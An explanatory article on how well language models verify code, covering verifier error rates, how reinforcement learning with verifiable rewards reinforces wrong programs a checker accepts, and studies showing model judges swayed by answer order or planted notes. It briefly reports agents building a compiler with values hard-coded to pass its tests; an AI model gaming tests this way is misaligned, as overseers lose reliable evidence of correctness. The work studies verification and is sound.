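# Can AI systems verify code written by language models? Model-based verifiers, their errors, and what those errors do to reasoning models in training

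## What does it mean for a model to verify code?

Verifying code means deciding whether a program does what its task requires. Programmers have traditionally done this by running the program on test inputs and by reviewing each other's changes. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of this reviewing and also write much of the code. A *verifier*, or checker, is anything that takes a task and a candidate program and returns a verdict of correct or incorrect, or a score. Developers use these verdicts to decide which code to keep. AI laboratories also use them as rewards when they train new models, so a model can learn bad habits from a verifier's errors.

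### More code than people can read

Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's own codebase in September 2026, and from July to September the average daily volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* takes both figures from the company's filing for its share sale. Volume is a fair measure of how much code there is to review, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cautions, about similar figures, that it is a poor measure of useful work.

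Human review has not kept pace with code production, at least at one company. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized business software firm whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, the number of pull requests (proposed code changes, which a colleague normally reviews before they take effect) had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%, and the share approved without comment stayed at around half. Developers did not revert a larger share of changes afterwards, which is some evidence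 against a sudden drop in quality, though they only revert a change once somebody has noticed a fault.

### What a verifier looks at

Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes an extreme case. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, and Sumner, who works at Anthropic, had Claude translate it into Rust in 11 days. The change added more than a million lines. Sumner read samples of the output and otherwise relied on two checks. The new version had to pass Bun's existing test suite, which has about a million assertions (statements of what some output should be). Two other instances of Claude also reviewed every line; each saw only the change and was told to assume it was wrong. By reading the code, one reviewer found a passage that compiled cleanly and looked plausible but would have freed the same block of memory twice. The first round of reviews took place before any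 of the new program worked, when the tests could not yet help.

A *test suite* is a set of inputs with expected outputs. The verifier runs the program on each input and accepts the program if every output matches the expected one. The verdict depends only on the program's behaviour on those inputs, not on how the program is written or what it would do on other inputs.

A *model judge* is a language model used as a verifier. It works from the text of the task and the program, and reaches a verdict by reasoning about what the program would do. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the general form, in which the judge receives one or more candidates, a criterion such as correctness or readability, and sometimes a reference solution. It returns a score, a ranking or a choice, often with an explanation.

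A *proof checker* is a small, trusted program that checks every step of a formal mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), an essay by Leonardo de Moura, the creator of the proof language Lean, explains that such a proof covers every possible input, while tests give only confidence that the code is correct.

These boundaries are partly a matter of convenience. A model can write the tests that a computer runs, and a model judge with the right tools can run code before it answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, puts tests and proof checkers in one class because both execute the answer.

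A verdict from any verifier can be used to accept or choose code, for example to decide whether to merge a change or to keep the best-scoring of twenty programs sampled for a task. An error then means accepting one bad program or rejecting one good one. A verdict can also be used as a reward in training. In that case the verifier scores many answers, people look at few of them, and the model being trained changes in response to the scores.

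Tests filled both roles before model judges did. Early measures of generated code compared its text with a reference solution, which penalises correct programs that are written differently. OpenAI's HumanEval benchmark of 2021 popularised running each program against unit tests (small tests of a single function) instead. It also popularised the measure pass@k, the share of tasks for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Developers then began using the same kind of check as a reward in training. Gupta and Joshi trace the term *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) to the Tülu 3 training recipe of 2024, and the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a *reasoning model*, or one trained to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Model judges for software appeared over the same years. He, Shi and colleagues found one study of them from 2023, 15 from 2024 and 26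 from the first eight months of 2025, most of them about generated code.

### Measuring a verifier's errors

A *false positive* is a wrong program that the verifier accepts, and a *false negative* is a correct program that it rejects. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of correct programs that the verifier accepts, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of wrong programs that it accepts. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, of which 100 are correct, and the verifier has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2.

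| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 90 | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Wrong programs | 180 (false positives) | 720 | 900 |
| All programs | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

*Youden's index*, J, is TPR minus FPR, here 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The measure dates from 1950, and *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses it to summarise how well a verifier tells correct programs from wrong ones. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one no better than chance has a J of 0. A negative J means that the verifier accepts wrong programs at a higher rate than correct ones. *Precision* is the share of accepted programs that are correct. Here it is only 90 of 270, or one third, even though the verifier accepts 90% of correct programs and rejects 80% of wrong ones.

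The generator is responsible for that. Wrong programs outnumber correct ones nine to one, and a fifth of a large pile is more than nine tenths of a small one. If c is the share of generated programs that are correct, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR}\cdot c}{\text{TPR}\cdot c + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-c)}$$

It is easier to think in odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a program is correct by TPR/FPR, which is 4.5 here, so odds of 1 to 9 before the check become 1 to 2 after it. If half of the programs were correct, the same verifier would have a precision of 82%. If one in a hundred were, precision would be about 4%. J would be 0.7 in every case, because each rate is a share within its own class. (This assumes that the verifier does equally well on every generator's programs. A stronger generator may make subtler mistakes, and then the FPR itself changes.)

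Even for a fixed generator, verifiers with the same J can differ in precision. A verifier with a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0 has a J of 0.7, like the one in the table, but every program it accepts is correct, although it rejects 30 of the 100 correct programs. Plain accuracy is an even worse guide. The verifier in the table gives the right verdict on 810 of 1,000 programs, while one that rejected every program would be right on 900 despite having a J of 0. Precision matters most to someone who puts accepted code into use. J matters more in training, where it determines the average direction of learning if the errors are random.

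### How a verdict becomes a reward

In RLVR an automatic check of each answer supplies the reward. The model in training goes by the name of the *policy*. DeepSeek-R1 learned by an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which now underlies most open reasoning models. One round of it has four steps:

1. The policy writes a group of G separate answers to the same task. Each answer is a *rollout*.
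2. The verifier gives each rollout a reward, usually 1 if it accepts and 0 if it rejects.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the rollout's *advantage*.
4. The algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and rollouts with a negative advantage become less so.

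For rollout i with reward r_i, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G) + \epsilon}$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The basic update in step 4, before the refinements that practical systems add, is

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters and η for the step size. Moving the parameters in the direction of the gradient makes answer y_i to task x more likely. The sign of the advantage determines whether the parameters move in that direction or the opposite one, and its size determines how far. Because GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group, it does not need a second model to estimate how good the answer should have been.

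If one of four rollouts is correct and the verifier makes no mistakes, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The table compares this group with three in which the verifier errs. The rollouts are in the same order in every group, with the correct one, if there is one, listed first.

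| The four programs | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| One correct, no verifier error | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| One correct, one wrong program also accepted | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| One correct, but rejected | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| None correct, one wrong program accepted | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

When all four rewards are equal, the policy learns nothing from the group, so the correct program in the third row has no effect on training. The last row has the same numbers as the first, so a wrong program is reinforced as strongly as the only correct program in a group would be. GRPO "amplifies whatever the verifier accepts", as Gupta and Joshi put it, because its formula contains rewards but no term for correctness.

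Groups like the one in the last row can be common. Suppose each rollout has a one in ten chance of being correct, as in the earlier example, and the verifier again has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, with independent errors. About 66% of groups of four then contain no correct program, and in 59% of those the verifier accepts at least one wrong program. In nearly four groups out of ten, therefore, the policy is rewarded only for wrong programs. Training may still work, because a correct program is 4.5 times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one. Over many groups this difference can outweigh the errors, provided they do not systematically favour a particular kind of wrong answer.

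Test suites, like model judges, can be wrong about whether a program is correct. Researchers often treat test results as the truth when they measure how well a model judges, but a suite usually runs the program on only a handful of its possible inputs. A function that takes two 64-bit integers has 2^128 of them, and a program that fails only on untested inputs will pass, which makes it a false positive. Gupta and Joshi cite an 80-fold expansion of HumanEval's tests that lowered pass@k by as much as 19% to 29%, because many programs that had counted as correct were wrong. Tests can also reject correct programs, for example by requiring one order of results where the task allows any. And a program can pass the tests without solving the task. De Moura's essay describes a 100,000-line compiler that AI agents at Anthropic built in two weeks. It can compile serious software, including the database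 SQLite, but by de Moura's account it also contains values hard-coded to satisfy its test suite.

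## How accurately do models judge code by reading it?

A judge that only reads code needs no test suite or working installation, and it can review a program that does not yet compile. Its accuracy depends a good deal on how the question is asked. In a large comparison from 2025, the best judge picked the correct program from a pair 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When asked whether a single program was correct, models from 2024 and 2025 rejected between a fifth and nine tenths of the correct ones. The slightly older GPT-4 Turbo accepted half of the wrong Java functions it saw. These results vary partly because the judges differ and partly because researchers built their evaluations differently.

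### Picking the correct one of two programs

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 26 judges could tell the good answer from the bad one in 5,352 pairs. The problems came from LiveCodeBench, a collection of 1,055 programming-contest problems published between May 2023 and April 2025. Strong models of the time, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote several programs for each problem. A program counted as good if it passed all of LiveCodeBench's tests and bad if it failed any. The researchers drew one of each at random and dropped any problem for which a model had produced only one kind.

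This gave 2,103 pairs for writing code. In another 2,409 pairs, which test code repair, the judge receives the problem, a faulty program with its error message, and two attempted fixes. In the remaining 840, it receives two test cases for the same problem, each with an input and an expected output, and must choose the one whose output is correct. General-purpose judges were instructed to work out their own answer before choosing, with no ties allowed. Each judge evaluated every pair twice, once in each order, and its score is the average of the two.

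| Judge (models of 2024 and 2025) | Reasoning model? | Writing code | Repair | Tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 82% | 85% | 79% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | yes | 79% | 83% | 77% | 80% |
| QwQ-32B | yes | 77% | 78% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 71% | 72% | 54% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 58% | 66% | 53% | 59% |
| Self-Taught-70B | no | 57% | 60% | 52% | 56% |

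All 17 reasoning models did better than the nine other judges, with each averaging between 63% and 82%, compared with 53% to 59% for the others. Model size and training as a judge mattered less. Qwen3-8B, a general model with 8 billion parameters, beat Self-Taught-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model trained specifically to judge. RM-R1-32B, a reasoning model with extra training as a judge, averaged 63%, while the similarly sized general model Qwen3-32B averaged 72%.

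Jiang and colleagues sorted pairs into easy, medium and hard by how many of the strongest judges got them right, and 43% of all pairs ended up as hard. On the hard pairs for writing code, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 43%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Low scores for strong judges are partly a result of the sorting, because these pairs were put in the hard group when strong judges got them wrong. The overall averages do not have this problem. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B averaged 57% over the whole benchmark and so is unlikely to have helped define the groups, yet it also fell to 42% on the hard pairs. If each judge made independent mistakes, Qwen would have stayed near its usual score, so different judges evidently go wrong on many of the same programs.

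Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the code. On the code-writing task, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly on 90% of the pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but on only about 70% of its own. Jiang and colleagues suspect that style and formatting influence the judges. Problem selection probably contributes too, because a stronger model solves the easy problems every time, which removes them from its share of the benchmark. A judge's score on one model's code therefore does not reliably predict its score on another's.

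Swapping the order of the two answers, which has no bearing on which is correct, also changed accuracy by up to 14 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and RM-R1-32B favored the second answer in all three kinds of task. Qwen3-32B was more accurate with the correct program first when the task was writing code, but with it second when the task was repairing code. Order affected Gemini 2.5 Pro the least. These errors add up when a judge has to get several comparisons right in a row. Jiang and colleagues also took sets of five programs for one problem and counted a success only if the judge preferred a correct program to every wrong one. On programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro, no judge succeeded more than 44% of the time.

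### From pairs to single verdicts

In practice, a checker rarely gets two programs with a guarantee that exactly one is correct. Jiang and colleagues therefore had ten open reasoning models score each program separately from 1 to 5, then compared the two scores. The models gave both programs the same score in 37% to 60% of pairs, with most models near half. QwQ-32B, for example, scored the correct program higher in 46% of pairs, the wrong one higher in 7%, and both the same in 47%. Breaking ties with a coin flip would give it an accuracy of 69%, compared with 77% when it sees the programs side by side.

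A little algebra connects pair scores with the error rates from the previous section. Suppose a judge accepts or rejects each program separately, picks the accepted one if only one is accepted, and tosses a coin otherwise. Let a be 1 if it accepts the good program and 0 if not, and let b be the same for the bad program. Its expected score on the pair is then ½(1 + a − b) in all four cases. The average of a over many pairs is the TPR and the average of b is the FPR, so

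$$\text{pair accuracy} = \frac{1 + \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}{2} = \frac{1+J}{2}$$

A pair accuracy of 82% therefore corresponds to a J of 0.64, and 59% corresponds to 0.18. These conversions overstate how well a judge does on single programs, because seeing two programs together helps. QwQ-32B's pair accuracy of 77% converts to a J of 0.54, but its scores from judging programs separately correspond to only about 0.39.

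### Judging one program against its description

Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, gave three models a task description and a program and asked whether the program met the requirement. The programs, all correct, came from HumanEval, MBPP (a set of short Python exercises) and QuixBugs (a small set of classic algorithms). With a plain yes-or-no prompt, GPT-4o accepted 52% of the HumanEval programs, Gemini 2.0 Flash 59% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 78%. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix, GPT-4o's figure dropped to 11%, Gemini's to 53% and Claude's to 67%.

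These percentages are only true positive rates, so a judge that accepted every program would have scored 100%. Jin and Chen's test of their improved prompts has the same problem. One prompt has the model describe what the task requires, then what the code does, and then compare the two. It raised GPT-4o's acceptance rate on HumanEval to 85%, but because the test included no incorrect programs, the increase doesn't show whether the model got better at judging code or just became more lenient.

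In the follow-up, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) fixed this defect by pairing each correct program with a faulty version. They tested five models on the resulting set of more than 1,400 programs. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct HumanEval programs and accepted 2% of the faulty ones, a J of 0.71. The same model had rejected 48% of the correct programs a year earlier, so small differences in the prompt or model version evidently matter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same rates as GPT-4o on HumanEval, but on MBPP it rejected 59% of the correct programs and accepted 7% of the faulty ones.

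GPT-4o again became stricter when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. On HumanEval, its wrong acceptances fell from four to none, while its wrong rejections rose from 43 to 120 out of 164. Jin and Chen's longer prompt left GPT-4o much worse at telling correct programs from faulty ones, with J falling from 0.71 to 0.27, though they describe the change as a trade-off between two kinds of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5's J fell less, from 0.71 to 0.63.

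Jin and Chen's prompts do not really test whether reasoning improves a model's answers, although they take their result to contradict that common belief. Their longest prompt asks for a yes or no first, then for an explanation and repaired code if the answer was no, so the explanation comes too late to inform the verdict. The wording does suggest, before the model answers, that the user expects to hear about faults. The reasoning models in *CodeJudgeBench* worked through the problem before choosing and did better than the other models, so the two results are compatible.

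The model mostly rejected code for its supposed behaviour, and seldom for style. In 48% of the 4,190 wrongful rejections with a stated reason, it claimed a general error of logic, often without giving an input that would show the error, and in 14% it invented a requirement. Some of the rejections may still be defensible, because most MBPP tasks are described in one sentence, and Jin and Chen concede that a reference program may implement only one of several reasonable readings. This ambiguity could explain part of the gap between MBPP and HumanEval.

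Both studies use small exercises. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, published in IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering, used functions from CoderEval, a benchmark drawn from real projects. Eight models judged 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions, some written by people and most by the same eight models. Test results determined whether each function counted as correct. The researchers first checked the tests and excluded 59 of the 460 problems because the reference solution failed its own tests, and another 27 because an empty function, or one that only returned a fixed value, passed.

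GPT-4 Turbo was the best judge. It accepted 72% of the correct Java functions and 50% of the wrong ones. For Python, it accepted 46% of the correct functions and 35% of the wrong ones. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python. The smaller models could barely tell correct functions from wrong ones. DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, for example, accepted 82% of the correct Java functions and 79% of the wrong ones. Using four different prompts, with and without a request for a rationale, hardly changed the results. Leaving out functions that depend on code the judge could not see also made little difference, so missing context does not explain the poor judgments.

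### Newer models on harder material

All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) reports results from November 2026 for current models on much harder material. Coding agents made series of requested changes in 140 real Python projects, and hidden tests derived from the projects' history determined whether each change was right. In one part of the experiment, a model accepted or rejected a finished implementation without knowing who had written it. The verdicts were right 53% of the time.

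Claude Opus 5.5, the agent that completed the most work in the main experiment, accepted 77% of the wrong implementations and rejected 8% of the correct ones. GPT-6 Astra accepted 40% of the wrong implementations and 42% of the correct ones, so its judgments were almost as uninformative as if it had ignored the code. A reviewer that can run a program should do at least as well as one that only reads it, so even if these models ran the code, reading alone should be about as accurate or worse.

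Reviewing a change to a real project requires understanding far more code than judging one short function. The mistakes are also likely to be subtler, because agents in this experiment submitted their work once their own tests passed, which removes the more obvious failures. The results therefore don't show that models have become worse at reading code since GPT-4o, and a current model would probably find most of the faults in Jin and Chen's exercises. The results suggest that the code models write, and the mistakes left in it, have become harder to judge at least as fast as models have become better at judging.

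### Too strict or too lenient?

Jin and Chen warn that models reject too much correct code, while Crupi and colleagues find that the best judge accepts too much buggy code, at least in Java. Most of this conflict disappears when the two error rates are compared side by side.

| Study | Judge | Programs | Correct accepted (TPR) | Wrong accepted (FPR) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen, 2026 | GPT-4o, verdict only | HumanEval | 74% | 2% | 0.71 |
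| Jin and Chen, 2026 | GPT-4o, with explanation and fix | HumanEval | 27% | 0% | 0.27 |
| Jin and Chen, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, verdict only | MBPP | 42% | 7% | 0.35 |
| Crupi and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Java functions | 72% | 50% | 0.22 |
| Crupi and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Python functions | 46% | 35% | 0.11 |
| Cuadron and Gupta, 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | changes to Python projects | 92% | 77% | 0.15 |
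| Cuadron and Gupta, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | changes to Python projects | 42% | 40% | 0.01 |

The wrong programs differ a great deal between these studies. Jin and Chen mostly used short reference solutions with one fault inserted, and the three commercial models accepted at most 11% of these on HumanEval and MBPP. Crupi and colleagues used incorrect functions that other models had written as real attempts at the task, so the mistakes are ones that are plausible to a language model. Models accept wrong code much more often when it contains mistakes of this kind.

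*DevBench* (2026), a benchmark for code completion, provides further tentative evidence of this. It uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade how relevant and helpful each completion is, partly because that model scored 75% on *CodeJudgeBench*. The model's grades agreed fairly well with human ratings across 450 completions, with a rank correlation of 0.81. In 50 cases they differed widely, mainly because the model rated plausible but buggy code too highly.

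Rejection of correct code seems to depend more on the prompt and on how exact the task description is. It also varies between models in ways that none of these studies explains. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra received the same kind of material, and one accepted most of it while the other rejected more than half. GPT-4 Turbo was lenient in Java and strict in Python. It is therefore a poor generalisation to call models either too strict or too lenient. On the harder tests, J is low whether the judge is strict or lenient, so its verdict is weak evidence of whether the code is correct. If half of all submissions are correct, a yes from GPT-4o on HumanEval raises the chance that a program is correct to 97%, while a yes from Claude Opus 5.5 on the project changes raises it only to 54%.

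Studies that report only plain accuracy add to the apparent conflict, because accuracy depends heavily on the share of correct programs. An extreme case is the early benchmark CodeJudge-Eval, which Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2024) built from 1,860 programs that 16 models had written for contest problems. In the easiest version, the judge must say whether a program is correct, fails to compile, or compiles but has errors. About 81% of the programs belong to the last group, partly because the researchers kept at most one program per problem for each type of outcome. Always answering "has errors" therefore gives an accuracy of 81%, compared with 84% for GPT-4o and 80% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Several small open models scored around 10%, which is about what a judge gets by accepting every program. The researchers recommend macro F1 instead, which weights the three groups equally. On that measure,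 Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 51, GPT-4o 38 and always answering "has errors" 30, so the ranking of the two models reverses.

### Changing the verdict without changing the code

Order alone can move a judge's accuracy by 14 points, so other irrelevant details may affect it too. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this on the pairs from *CodeJudgeBench*. They added a one-line note about each answer to the prompt without changing the code. One note described the first answer as confident and constructive in tone and the second as hesitant. Others called the first answer a refined revision, credited it to a well-known model or described it as long and detailed. They tested twelve biases, including order, on two small open models and one unnamed GPT model.

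Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, an open model specialised in code, reacted most strongly. These are its scores for writing code:

| Note about the first answer | Correct program first | Correct program second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 44.3% | 52.6% |
| Confident in tone | 92.6% | 8.4% | 50.5% |
| A refined revision | 86.9% | 16.8% | 51.9% |
| Long and detailed | 30.4% | 72.1% | 51.2% |

With the note about tone, the model chose the first answer more than 90% of the time, whatever the code was, yet its average accuracy hardly changes from row to row. Averaging over both orders, as *CodeJudgeBench* does, gives a fair estimate of accuracy but hides how the judge chose, because a judge that bases its choice on the note and one that picks at random both score near 50%.

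The notes in this experiment gave no information about which program was correct, and a judge that had found the bug would not have needed them. In other settings, some of these notes could be legitimate evidence, because a revision edited for correctness is probably correct more often than a first draft, and a human reviewer would take that into account.

Qwen3-4B, a general reasoning model, was more accurate and less easily swayed. The note about a refined revision raised its score from 68% to 77% when the correct program came first and lowered it from 75% to 65% when it came second. These figures cover only the 44% of cases in which it produced a usable verdict. In the rest, it often kept writing until it ran out of space. The refined-revision note raised the GPT model's score on the code-writing task from about 80% to 89%, while crediting the first answer to a well-known model lowered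 its score on the test-case task from 77% to 63%. To save money, the researchers ran the GPT model only with the correct answer first, so its gains may reflect only a stronger bias towards the first answer.

Variable names and misleading comments also sway judges, according to the July 2026 version of the benchmark paper (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found in *Don’t Judge Code by Its Cover* that judges remain vulnerable to such superficial features even when prompted to write test cases before giving a score. In the 2025 version of the benchmark paper, removing all comments lowered average accuracy by about one point, so accurate comments seem to help a little.

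Asking a model the same question twice is an easy way to check whether its verdicts are stable. When Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard gave the GPT model the same prompt twice, it made the same choice in 85% of the pairs for writing code, 93% of those for repair and 70% of those for test cases. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B did so in only 59%, 66% and 50%, and random choices between two options would match 50% of the time. With the note about a confident tone, Qwen's agreement on writing code rose to 86%. It rose because the model was following the note, so agreement between runs is weak evidence that a judge has examined the code.

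## Why do models that can write correct code misjudge it?

For many problems, checking an answer is easier than finding it, because a correct answer contains everything needed to confirm it. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 takes some searching, but a single multiplication confirms that 89 × 97 = 8,633. A proof checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones, however long it took somebody to find the proof. A finished Sudoku is also easy to check. People often assume the same is true of code, so a model that can write a correct program should have little trouble recognising one.

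A program is correct only if it gives the right output for every permitted input, and there are normally too many inputs to try them all. By Rice's theorem, no single procedure can decide correctness for every program, although a proof can settle the question for a particular one. One failing input is enough to show that a program is wrong, and the fault is easy to confirm once that input is known. But a judge has to find the input first, and that can be as hard as writing the program.

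### One overlooked case

Suppose the task is to work out how many hours of the day a meeting room is in use, given a list of bookings in whole hours that may overlap. A model submits this function:

```python
def hours_in_use(bookings):
    total = 0
    last_end = 0
    for start, end in sorted(bookings):
        if start < last_end:
            start = last_end
        total += end - start
        last_end = end
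    return total
```

The function goes through the bookings in order of starting time and, when two overlap, tries to count only the new part of the later one. For bookings from 9 to 11 and from 10 to 12 it returns 3, which is right. For bookings from 9 to 12 and from 10 to 11 the answer should also be 3, but it returns 2:

| Booking | Start after adjustment | Hours added | Total | last_end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
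| 9 to 12 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 to 11 | 12 | −1 | 2 | 11 |

To catch this error, a judge has to notice that the function sorts bookings by start time, not finish time. A later booking can therefore finish first, in which case its adjusted start falls after its end and the function adds a negative number of hours. Each line looks correct on its own, and a longer example can hide the error. With a third booking from 11 to 13, the function returns the correct answer, 4, because it adds back the hour it subtracted.

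A model writing its own solution to this task could avoid the difficulty, for example by putting every booked hour into a set and counting the members. When it judges a program, it has to follow whatever method the program uses instead of choosing one it handles well.

In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models whether each of 500 C programs of up to 400 lines had a stated property, such as always terminating or never accessing memory outside its bounds. Half of the programs violated the property, according to formal verification tools. Every model was right about at least 84% of the programs that had the property, but the share of violations detected ranged from 92% for Claude Opus 4.7 down to 39% for Qwen3-Coder-30B. In one run, the models together missed 1,069 violations and raised only 148 false alarms.

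Bayer and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 sort the missed violations by cause. In 44% of them, the verifier overlooked the input or path that triggers the fault. In another 27%, it described the fault and then dismissed it. Devstral 2, for example, worked out that a program wrote 41 bytes into a 40-byte structure, but called this acceptable because the program would not crash. Most of the rest were mistakes in logic or arithmetic.

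Violations were harder to find in longer programs. Qwen3-32B detected 90% of them in programs of up to 25 lines but only 32% in programs of 101 to 200 lines, where even Claude Opus 4.7 fell to 78%. Accuracy on sound programs hardly changed for most models. One would expect both results if a judge answers "correct" whenever it finds no fault.

### Reading the intended program

A judge can also go wrong on an input it does consider, by predicting what the program should do instead of what the program actually does. *The Counterfeit Conundrum* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied "counterfeits", incorrect programs that pass a weak check, such as a tenth of the tests. When half of the programs were counterfeits, CodeLlama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 judged about 60% correctly, and GPT-4 about 80%.

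In a second experiment, Gu and colleagues removed the task description and asked for the program's output on a given input. The models did much worse on inputs where a counterfeit fails, and they often gave the output that a correct program would have produced, evidently because they had inferred the program's purpose from its code. In the booking example, a model making this error would predict 3 for the bookings from 9 to 12 and from 10 to 11. *SolidCoder* (2026) describes the same failure on difficult algorithmic problems as a "Mental-Reality Gap" between what a model predicts code will do and what the code does when run.

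GPT-4 made this mistake less often than the other models, and all of them are now old. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, provides more recent evidence. According to its abstract, which gives no figures, models from several families were often less accurate at checking answers than at solving the same tasks, which included writing programs. They accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected incorrect ones, and they missed small, local errors in nearly correct solutions. Giving them explicit criteria improved their verdicts.

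### Harder problems and stronger writers

The difficulty of a problem and the ability of the model that wrote the answer affect different kinds of verification error, at least outside programming. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 14 open models and GPT-4o answer 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 natural-language reasoning problems. Each model then judged answers from all 15.

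As problems became harder, the judges accepted a smaller share of correct answers, while the share of wrong answers they rejected showed no consistent trend. The judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results, so a judge that solved it incorrectly would reject a correct answer. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections contained a mistake in its own solution.

The ability of the model that wrote the answer mainly affected the verifier's false positive rate. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics answers written by Llama-3.1-8B, but 83% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. This comparison used only problems that every model got wrong at least once, so harder problems do not explain the difference. Weaker models more often contradicted themselves, made basic arithmetic mistakes or gave no final answer, and a verifier can spot such errors without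 following the whole argument.

A judge's ability to solve problems helped most at medium difficulty, where its correlation with judging accuracy was above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of correct answers accepted and wrong answers rejected) levelled off at around 0.65, which corresponds to a J of 0.3. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, yet their balanced accuracy differed by about 0.1, so being able to solve a problem is not enough to judge other attempts at it.

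The effect of difficulty probably carries over only partly to code. A judge can check a mathematics solution by solving the problem itself and comparing answers, since correct solutions normally end in the same one. But correct programs for the same problem may share almost no lines, so the judge has to compare what they do on every input. Gu and colleagues found almost no relation between how often a model solved a programming problem and how well it judged programs for it.

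They also found that counterfeits from weaker and stronger models were equally hard to judge, which seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues. However, they had already discarded programs that failed the weak checks, which removed many of the obvious mistakes that make a weak model's programs easy to judge. In *CodeJudgeBench*, which did not filter programs in this way, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged its own programs less accurately than those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This could be because its own mistakes are subtler, or because a judge has particular trouble detecting mistakes it would make itself.

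### Mistakes that resemble the judge's own

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) examined the second possibility in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, using 37 models and nine sets of tasks. The tasks ranged from Sudoku and mathematics to factual questions, but did not include programming. The study compared models checking their own answers, those of another model in the same family (such as a different size of Llama 3), and those of a model from another family.

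Their measure, *verifier gain*, is the judge's precision minus the solver's accuracy. It is the improvement one would get by asking the solver for new answers until the judge accepts one, with no limit on attempts. If c is the share of the solver's answers that are correct, the precision formula from the first section gives

$$\text{gain} = \text{precision} - c = \frac{c\,(1-c)\,J}{\text{TPR}\cdot c + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-c)}$$

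The denominator is the share of answers that the judge accepts. The verifier in the earlier example had a precision of one third on a model that was right 10% of the time, so its gain is 23 percentage points. The gain is positive whenever J is positive, but it is small if the solver is nearly always right, because there is little left to improve.

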